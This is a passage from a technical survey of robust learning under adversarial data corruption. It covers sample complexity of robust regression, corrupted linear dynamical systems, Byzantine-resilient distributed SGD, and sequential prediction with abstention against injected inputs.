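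The ratio is d in general, and nobody has shown that it has to be. Diakonikolas and colleagues list the best possible trade-off between samples and memory as an open problem for estimating a mean, where the same gap appears, and say a similar question arises for optimization problems such as regression. In their proof, the extra factor comes from how accurately the gradients' covariance must be estimated. After a rough initial trimming, gradients can still be as long as √(d/ε), and estimating their covariance to within a relative error of a takes about (d/ε)/a² samples. The repeated multiplications use different batches, and the proof requires a to be about 1/√d to keep the scores accurate, which multiplies d/ε by d. A method that tolerated rougher covariance estimates might need far less data.

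A longer version of the theorem allows non-Gaussian covariates with bounded fourth moments. Their variance may also differ between directions, but not by much. The average gradient is weak in a direction where the covariates vary little, but the filter's error is as large there as in other directions. If the variance is 1 in most directions and 0.1 in one of them, a coefficient error of 1 in that direction produces an average gradient of only 0.1. At ε = 0.01, the filter's error is also about 0.1, so the filtered gradient doesn't show whether the coefficient needs correcting. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, which is 10 in this example. The method requires κ√ε to be below some constant.

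### What stored data allows

The known method's extra factor of d, a hundredfold increase in the example, comes from using little memory and one pass, not from robustness alone. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* lists algorithms from 2020 and 2021 that store the data and need only about d/ε samples for an error of order √ε when κ is bounded, even against an adaptive adversary. In the example that is 10,000 samples, the same as on clean data.

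Storing the data also allows smaller errors. If the learner knows that the clean covariates are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart's 2018 algorithm reaches an error of order ε log(1/ε) from about d/ε² samples. With the example's numbers, a million samples give an error of 0.046.

When every descent step uses the same stored samples, b depends on them and may happen to point along one of the clean covariate vectors. That vector has length √d, so that sample's residual can be about √d and its gradient about d. The squared gradient is then about d², so this one clean sample can dominate the variance unless there are more than d² samples. The 2018 algorithm therefore ignores samples with large residuals while it filters, but puts them back at the end of each round because they may include more clean samples than false ones.

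Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, remove the factor log(1/ε) for the weaker Huber adversary. They achieve error of order ε, which matches the floor, with about d/ε² samples and in almost linear time. They select updates by their responses and examine the covariates, rather than filtering gradients. If a single coefficient is 0.05, for example, clean updates with responses near 2 have covariates that average about 0.1. In general, the covariates of the selected updates are nearly Gaussian with a mean proportional to β, so the learner can estimate β by robustly estimating that mean. The learner must first subtract a rough fit, because the theorem assumes that the remaining coefficients are small. The mean estimator also has a one-pass version, but the regression theorem is for stored data.

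Both of these algorithms rely on knowing the covariance of the clean covariates. Without it, a variance of 2 in some direction could come from either an attack or the clean data. The 2018 solution first estimates the covariance robustly, then rescales the covariates so that they vary equally in all directions. This takes another d²/ε² covariate vectors without responses, or 100 million in the example. An exponential-time estimator needs only about d/ε², so the extra samples come from limiting computation time.

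Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that fast algorithms need about d² samples to reach an error well below √ε when the covariance is unknown. Their result covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions of a single sample. All the robust high-dimensional methods known at the time were of this kind. To reach such an error, a statistical query algorithm must make either exponentially many queries or one so precise that answering it takes about d² samples. In their construction, the false updates hide the direction of β. For any given response, the covariates match a standard Gaussian in their first three moments along that direction, so simple averages don't reveal it.

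This evidence is much weaker when corruption is rare. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* extends the bound to any condition number, but its sample count is d² divided by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/ε. Like the 2018 bound, this one is informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d, which is about 7% for d = 1,000,000. At ε = 1%, it is almost uninformative for realistic dimensions.

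The same 2026 paper reports a recent covariance estimator that needs roughly ε²d² + d samples, ignoring small extra powers of d. It also reports evidence that the ε²d² term may be necessary. That term is smaller than d when ε is below 1/√d.

The paper's own algorithm skips the covariance estimate. Against an adaptive adversary, it reaches an error of order √(εκ) from about d/ε⁴ samples, provided εκ is at most a small constant. This condition is milder than the one-pass method's, allowing κ up to the order of 100 instead of 10 at ε = 0.01. The number of samples grows more slowly than d², but it is very large when corruption is rare. In the example, it is 10 billion, compared with 100 million for estimating the covariance first. The algorithm needs fewer samples than that approach only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 in the example.

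The table lists these results for σ = 1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors from the sample counts. The example column uses d = 100 and ε = 0.01. "Dataset" means that the method stores every sample.

| Method | Adversary | Samples | Example | Error | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged SGD | None | d/ε | 10,000 | √ε | About d |
| One-pass filter, κ bounded | One corrupted distribution | d²/ε | 1 million | √ε | About d |
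| Stored data, κ bounded | Adaptive | d/ε | 10,000 | √ε | Dataset |
| Stored data, covariance known (2018) | Adaptive | d/ε² | 1 million | ε log(1/ε) | Dataset |
| Stored data, covariance known (2023) | Huber | d/ε² | 1 million | ε | Dataset |
| Stored data, covariance estimated first (2018) | Adaptive | d²/ε² | 100 million | ε log(1/ε) | Dataset |
| Stored data, covariance unknown (2026) | Adaptive | d/ε⁴ | 10 billion | √(εκ) | Dataset |

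In the example, storing 10,000 samples takes about a million numbers. The one-pass method reads a million samples but keeps only a few hundred numbers, which can be worthwhile when data are plentiful and memory is scarce. If the stream contains only 50,000 updates, the one-pass guarantee doesn't apply, and the learner would do better to store them.

### When each update depends on the last

All the methods in the table assume that clean updates are independent. In many streams they are not, because the system that produces the data has a memory of its own. A linear dynamical system is the standard model. Its state is a vector x that changes according to

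next x = Ax + noise,

and the learner wants to estimate the matrix A from one long run. This is a regression in which each state is first the response to the previous state and then the covariate for the next one.

Falsifying the record of one state therefore corrupts two updates, one with a false response and one with a false covariate. Methods that trust the covariates don't work here, even if the adversary doesn't intend to attack the covariates. In a system whose state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and noise of variance 1, changing one state from 1 to 100 in a record of 1,000 transitions lowers the least-squares estimate of A from about 0.9 to about 0.32. Most of the damage comes from the transition in which 100 is the covariate and the next state is still close to 1.

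*RobustLDS* (October 2026) adapts trimmed least squares to this structure. The learner chooses a set of states to distrust and drops every transition that involves one of them, whereas the usual version chooses a set of updates to discard. Searching all sets of states would take too long, so the paper proposes several approximations that alternate between estimating A and choosing the states.

It also proposes an estimator with an error guarantee. The estimator extends She and Owen's model, which adds one shift per update, by giving each transition a vector of shifts. The penalty depends on the vector's length, so the estimator tends to treat a transition as either entirely clean or corrupted. Before fitting, the learner drops any transition in which either state has an implausibly large coordinate.

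This cutoff is much cruder than a spectral filter. According to *RobustLDS*, the more refined filters are hard to transfer because their proofs rely on averages of independent data converging at a known rate, and those proofs fail when the data are dependent. The one-pass filter also uses rejection sampling, which needs each new batch to consist of independent draws from the same distribution. Consecutive states are not independent, and their covariance depends on A, which the learner doesn't know.

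The theorem assumes that the adversary chooses the times of its k corruptions without seeing the data, although the false values may depend on everything else. It also requires a stable system, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away, and a matrix A with only m nonzero entries. If the state has p coordinates and the record has n states, the error in A is at most of order

√((m + pk)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. With p = 50, m = 150, k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.07, and nearly all of it comes from the corruption. For independent updates, the corresponding corruption term is only of order k/n, or 0.0001. The authors think that the smaller rate is possible here too if the learner only wants A and not the individual corruptions, but they have not proved it.

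In the experiments, the system had 50 coordinates and 150 nonzero entries in A, and the records contained 50 to 800 states. Random heavy-tailed errors corrupted up to 10% of the states. Most of the robust estimators improved as the record grew, though more and more slowly, while ordinary least squares did not. At 10% corruption, the most accurate method decided about states and transitions together. For a system of this size, the theorem requires at least about 250,000 states, far more than these records contain, so the experiments and the theorem support the approach in different conditions.

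The learner is better off if it can restart the system many times. The states within a run still depend on one another, but the runs are independent, so the learner can treat each run as a single observation. *RobustLDS* cites a 2025 result by Kanakeri and Mitra that the error remains small in this setting even when an adaptive adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the runs.

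## Traceable sources and the option to abstain

Grouping states by run helps because every state in a run has the same origin. Updates also share an origin when the same sensor, user or computer sends many of them. The methods described so far mostly treat updates as anonymous. A learner that knows which source sent each update can judge that source by its whole record, which can remove the error floor.

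### Judging machines by their totals

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) studies a learner that coordinates m machines. In each iteration, the learner sends its current estimate to every machine, and each machine returns one gradient computed from a fresh sample. A fraction ε of the machines, less than half, are Byzantine, meaning they can send any vector and coordinate with one another. An honest gradient equals the true average gradient plus noise of limited length.

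Suppose a faulty machine shifts every gradient by 0.2 standard deviations in one fixed direction. The shift is too small to detect in any single gradient, but in the machine's running total it grows in proportion to the number of iterations, while the noise grows only as the square root of that number. The total is off by 2 of its own standard deviations after 100 iterations and by 10 after 2,500, far outside the range of the honest machines.

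The learner has no correct total to check against, so it compares the machines' totals with one another. It picks as a reference any machine whose total is close to the totals of more than half the machines, then permanently expels every machine whose total is too far from the reference. The permitted distance grows as √T, where T is the number of iterations, with a logarithmic factor that makes ever expelling an honest machine very unlikely.

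One total per machine isn't enough, because a machine could push the estimate right whenever the estimate is right of its starting point, and left whenever it is left of it. These pushes can cancel in the total and still keep the estimate away from β. The harm from a false component Δ at the estimate b depends on Δ's inner product with b − β, which splits into b − b₀ and b₀ − β, where b₀ is the starting point. Since b₀ − β never changes, the ordinary total limits the harm from that part. For the other part, the learner keeps a second total, of each gradient's inner product with b − b₀. As a third check, the learner expels any machine that sends a single gradient far from the majority's.

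Faulty machines can still stay within these limits, but they then do little damage. If a machine's total may be off by about √T, its average false component is at most about 1/√T. A fraction ε of such machines shifts the average gradient by ε/√T, while the honest noise, averaged over mT gradients, contributes 1/√(mT). With the starting distance and the noise bound both set to 1, and ignoring logarithms, the number of iterations needed for an excess loss of a is therefore about

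1/(a²m) + ε²/a².

For m = 100 machines, ε = 0.1 and a = 0.01, each term is 100, so the learner needs 200 iterations, compared with 100 without faults. (The full theorem adds a 1/a term in both cases, which makes the comparison 300 to 200.) A learner that robustly averages the gradients within each iteration, as in the median-of-means method that Alistarh and colleagues describe, needs about 1/a² gradients from each machine per iteration and at least 1/a iterations, or a million gradients per machine in total.

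These figures omit large constants. With the theorem's constants and a failure probability of 1%, the guarantee for this example requires about 5.9 million iterations, or about 470,000 without faults.

### Why the error floor disappears

Alistarh and colleagues also prove that, for ε below 0.1, no method can improve on the two terms by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof treats all T gradients from one machine as a single observation. An adversary that controls a fraction ε of anonymous updates can disguise a displacement of about εσ. Averaging T gradients from one machine reduces the noise by a factor of √T, so an adversary that controls a fraction ε of the machines can disguise only about εσ/√T. This displacement approaches zero as T grows, even though the fraction of faulty machines stays the same.

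Adding machines doesn't have the same effect, because it reduces only the clean term. At ε = 0.1, going from 100 machines to 10,000 reduces the clean term from 100 iterations to 1 but leaves the corruption term at 100. The corruption term is smaller than the clean term only when ε is below 1/√m, which is 10% for 100 machines and 1% for 10,000.

The theorem covers convex losses and applies to linear regression if the covariates, the noise and the region of possible coefficients are all bounded. If the covariates are also well spread out, the average loss is strongly convex, with curvature μ, and the count falls to about 1/(μam) + ε²/(μa). Corruption still starts to dominate at ε = 1/√m. Both counts grow with the square of the noise bound, which depends on the number of coefficients, d. For standard normal covariates, the noise in a gradient near β has a typical length of σ√d, so the counts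 grow in proportion to d.

### Short bursts and changing identities

A total over the whole run can miss a short burst of corrupted gradients, because its limit grows with the length of the run. In a run of a million iterations, the limit is about 1,000, ignoring constants, so a machine that has been honest for half the run could then send gradients that are each wrong by 1 for about 1,000 iterations before the learner expelled it. This hardly affects an average over all the estimates, but it can ruin the estimate in use at the time. With a total over 10,000 iterations, the limit is about 100, so the learner would expel the machine after about 100 bad iterations. But this shorter total would miss a constant shift smaller than about 0.01, whereas the full total can reveal one of 0.001.

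Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use two windows of different lengths at once. Each window's totals restart from zero at fixed intervals, so a burst that spans a restart can do up to twice the permitted damage. Their theorem covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, and different parts of the proof need different window lengths. Corruption affects the number of iterations in the same way as before, with the number proportional to ε² + 1/m.

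They tested the method by training an image classifier on ten machines, four of them faulty. In one attack, the faulty machines coordinated to shift the average gradient by 0.3 standard deviations, which looks normal in any single iteration. Four defences that keep no history had final test accuracies of 21% to 33%, while the method with two windows reached 91.8%, about the same as training on the honest gradients alone.

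They also designed an attack against their own method, in which the faulty machines sent honest gradients with the sign reversed and the length reduced. At 0.6 times the normal length, the learner caught none of the faulty machines, and accuracy fell to 89.3%. At 0.7 times, it caught some, and accuracy didn't fall. The undetected attack did more harm on a harder dataset with 100 categories, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under the standard attacks.

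All of this requires each machine to stay either honest or faulty. If the adversary could take over a different set of machines in every iteration, the false gradients would be spread evenly over all the totals, and comparing the totals would not identify the faulty machines. Allen-Zhu and colleagues relax the requirement by readmitting every machine at the end of each long window. Faulty and honest machines can then switch roles between windows, and a machine that failed temporarily can rejoin.

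### Repeating a computation

If the learner supplies the data as well as the current estimate, it can give several machines the same task. Honest machines then return identical answers, so the learner doesn't have to allow for noise. If at most f machines are faulty, at least one of any f + 1 answers comes from an honest machine, so if all the answers agree, they are correct. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the learner can't tell which. With 2f + 1 answers, at least f + 1 come from honest machines, so the majority answer is correct. These are the d + k and d + 2k counts for noiseless regression, with d = 1 and k = f.

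With 100 machines and f = 10, the learner needs 11 copies of a gradient to detect an error and 21 to correct it. If it repeats every gradient, an iteration produces only nine different gradients with detection, or four with correction, instead of 100. The learner can reduce this repetition by starting with 11 copies and requesting ten more only when they disagree. It then uses the majority result to identify and expel at least one faulty machine. This can happen at most ten times, so all the corrections together take at most 100 extra computations.

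The learner can save more by checking at random. If it recomputes 1% of the gradients itself, a machine that sends 500 false ones escapes detection with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The size of the falsification makes no difference, so this also catches changes too small to show up in a total. (In practice, the learner has to allow for small rounding differences between machines.)

However, repetition detects only false computations. If a sensor reports a false response, every honest machine computes the same gradient from it. Checking the data requires a second measurement, and even two uncorrupted measurements differ because of noise.

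### Declining to predict

A learner that can't trace or repeat its updates may still be able to decline to answer when an input looks suspicious. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) model this option for online classification in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Their model assumes correct labels, so it doesn't cover false responses, and it doesn't cover regression.

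Before the stream starts, the adversary chooses a distribution of clean inputs and a rule, from a class the learner knows, that labels every input 0 or 1. In each round, the adversary either has a clean input drawn at random from the distribution or injects an input of its choice. The learner sees the input, predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label. It never finds out which inputs were injected. Its error is the number of wrong predictions in all rounds plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstentions on injected inputs do not count, and the adversary may inject any number of inputs.

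Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 at or above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. The labels seen so far leave an undecided interval between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. If the learner had to answer every time, an adversary could keep injecting inputs from this interval and cause a mistake in a constant fraction of rounds. A learner that abstains in the interval makes no mistakes. It also rarely abstains on clean inputs, because injected inputs only shrink the interval, and a clean input can fall in it only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier clean input on its side. The probability of this is at most 2/i for the i-th clean input, so the learner abstains on at most about 28 clean inputs in a million rounds on average.

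Abstaining whenever the answer is uncertain fails for more flexible classes. If the label is 1 inside an unknown interval and the learner has seen only 0s, almost any new input could lie in a very short interval that contains none of the earlier inputs, so the learner would keep abstaining. It has to predict on some uncertain inputs and learn from its mistakes.

### When the learner knows the clean distribution

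To decide when to take that risk, the learner needs to measure how much uncertainty remains. Goel and colleagues measure it using shattering. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label them in every possible combination of 0s and 1s. The VC dimension of a class, written v here to avoid confusion with d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 3 for straight lines that divide a plane.

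Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine the shattering probabilities into one number. Let ρₖ be the probability that the remaining candidate rules shatter k fresh clean inputs, with ρ₀ = 1. The learner calculates

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵛρᵥ,

where β is now a setting that the user chooses, not the regression coefficients. For a new input, the learner works out what Θ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. It abstains if both values exceed three-quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

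Each mistake therefore reduces Θ to at most three-quarters of its previous value. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵛ and never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains a candidate, so there are at most v log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. Both values of Θ can stay large only if the new input combines with unusually many shattered sets to form larger ones. A clean input does this with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs in n rounds is at most 2n/β.

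For thresholds, Θ = 1 + βρ₁, where ρ₁ is the probability that a clean input falls in the undecided interval. With β = n = 1,000,000, the learner abstains only when ρ₁ is below one in a million. Otherwise, it predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of the interval undecided, so each mistake at least halves ρ₁. After about 20 mistakes, almost no clean inputs fall in the interval.

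With β = n, the general bounds are about 3.5v log n mistakes and two abstentions on clean inputs. Goel and colleagues earlier proved bounds of v² log n mistakes and 6v clean abstentions. For v = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds fall from about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions to about 480 and two. Both results allow an adaptive adversary, but the learner must know the distribution of clean inputs exactly. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) leaves open how many trusted clean samples could replace this knowledge.

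### When the clean distribution is unknown

Without that knowledge, the cost can rise from a multiple of log n to a multiple of √n, even when v = 1. Edelman and Goel prove this with a tree. For a million rounds, let every node have 1,000 branches. The true rule gives label 1 to nodes on a hidden path down from the root and 0 to all others. The stream has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Within a block, each input is drawn at random from the 1,000 nodes directly below one node of the path. Only one of those 1,000 nodes is on the path. One randomly chosen block contains the clean inputs. The adversary generates the other 999 blocks in the same way, so the learner can't tell which block is clean.

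A learner that predicts 0 for every new node makes a mistake when the node on the path first appears. This happens in 63% of the blocks, for about 630 mistakes in total. A learner that instead abstains on every new node until it has seen the one on the path makes no mistakes, but it abstains about 430 times per block, including the clean one. Edelman and Goel show that every learner's combined error is of order √n in this example.

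Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend the bound to learners that weight the two kinds of error unequally. For any exponent α between 0 and 1, there is an adversary that forces either at least n^α/32 mistakes or at least n^(1−α)/2 clean abstentions on average. With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is 31 mistakes or 500 clean abstentions.

Thresholds are much easier than this worst case because abstaining in the undecided interval works without knowing the distribution. For every class with v = 1, Goel and colleagues had already given a learner with a combined error of about √n, up to logarithmic factors. For larger v, the question was whether a learner could match the lower bound in general.

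The first general guarantee, from Yu and Blanchard, is n^(3α) mistakes and about v²n^(1−α) clean abstentions against an oblivious adversary, for α up to 1/3. Blanchard and colleagues improve this to n^α and vn^(1−α), for 0 ≤ α < 1, and prove a lower bound that matches this tradeoff up to constant factors. The table applies the results to lines in a plane, with v = 3 and a million rounds. It omits constants and logarithmic factors except in the first row.

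| Result | Clean distribution | Adversary | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | Adaptive | 144 | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard, α = 1/6 | Unknown | Oblivious | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, α = 1/2 | Unknown | Oblivious | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Edelman and Goel | Unknown | Adaptive | 10,000 combined | |

The logarithmic factor makes the second row's guarantee useless at this length. Constants also matter in the third row, where the explicit bound allows about 6,900 mistakes when β = 0.001, which corresponds to α = 1/2.

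The improved method can't estimate shattering probabilities from past inputs, because an adversary can distort them. If it injects many copies of one input, each copy's label follows from the others, so a growing share of past labels is determined even though the learner knows no more about clean inputs. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count sets of past inputs instead. A set counts if its inputs could still have any combination of labels given only the labels outside the set, and a set of size k has weight βᵏ, with β now small. A new input raises the total weight by a factor of at most 1 + β, and a mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so mistakes can occur in only a small fraction of rounds, roughly proportional to β.

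The bound on abstentions on clean inputs comes from counting the past inputs that would have made the learner abstain if they had arrived last. There are at most about 2v/β of these, however long the history. Clean inputs arrive in random order, so the probability that the i-th one is among them is at most about 2v/(βi). Summing over the stream bounds the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs by about (2v/β) log n, and giving older inputs more weight removes the logarithm.

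This argument requires an oblivious adversary. An adaptive one could inject different inputs if the clean inputs arrived in a different order, so the histories would no longer be comparable. For linear classifiers, a separate method by Blanchard and colleagues achieves the same exponents against an adaptive adversary. But its bound on clean abstentions contains a factor of (log n)⁵, which is about 500,000 for a million rounds, so the bound is informative only for much longer streams.

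### What regression would require

None of these four papers covers regression with corrupted responses, and their proofs don't carry over directly. The limit on mistakes depends on the true rule remaining a candidate, and a single false label can rule it out. If the true threshold is 0.5 and the adversary labels 0.2 as 1, the learner rules out every threshold above 0.2, including the true one. In regression, noise would rule out the true coefficients even without an adversary. A proof for regression would have to let the learner keep every candidate that fits most responses to within the noise, and show that the uncertainty still shrinks after enough mistakes. Goel and colleagues suggest extending their model to adversarial labels, and Edelman and Goel mention 2025 work by Carolin Heinzler on a variant in which no rule has to fit every label.

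The learner also sees the response only after deciding whether to abstain, so abstaining can protect it from a strange covariate but not from a false response to an ordinary one. In the second case its prediction may be good, and the danger comes from learning from the response afterwards. It would need to decide separately whether to use the update, which brings back the problem of false discards and missed attacks.

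The definition of a mistake would also have to change. Noise makes every numerical prediction slightly wrong, so a mistake would have to mean an error above some tolerance. The theorem would have to measure that error against the clean prediction ⟨x, β⟩, as Chen and colleagues do, because the observed response may be false. The definition of shattering would likewise have to ignore differences smaller than the tolerance.

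Even then, abstention couldn't remove all the harm from false responses. In the earlier example with covariates of 0 and 1, an adversary that falsifies the responses of all k updates with x = 1 can make β = R look like β = −R with clean responses. On each of these updates, the learner can abstain, which counts against it in the clean case, or predict, which produces an error of at least R in one of the two cases. Errors of at least R and abstentions on clean updates therefore total at least k across the two cases, and at least k/2 in one of them. A theorem for regression might allow unlimited injected covariates with correct responses, as the classification results do, but its bound would have to grow at least in proportion to k if the adversary can choose which responses to falsify.
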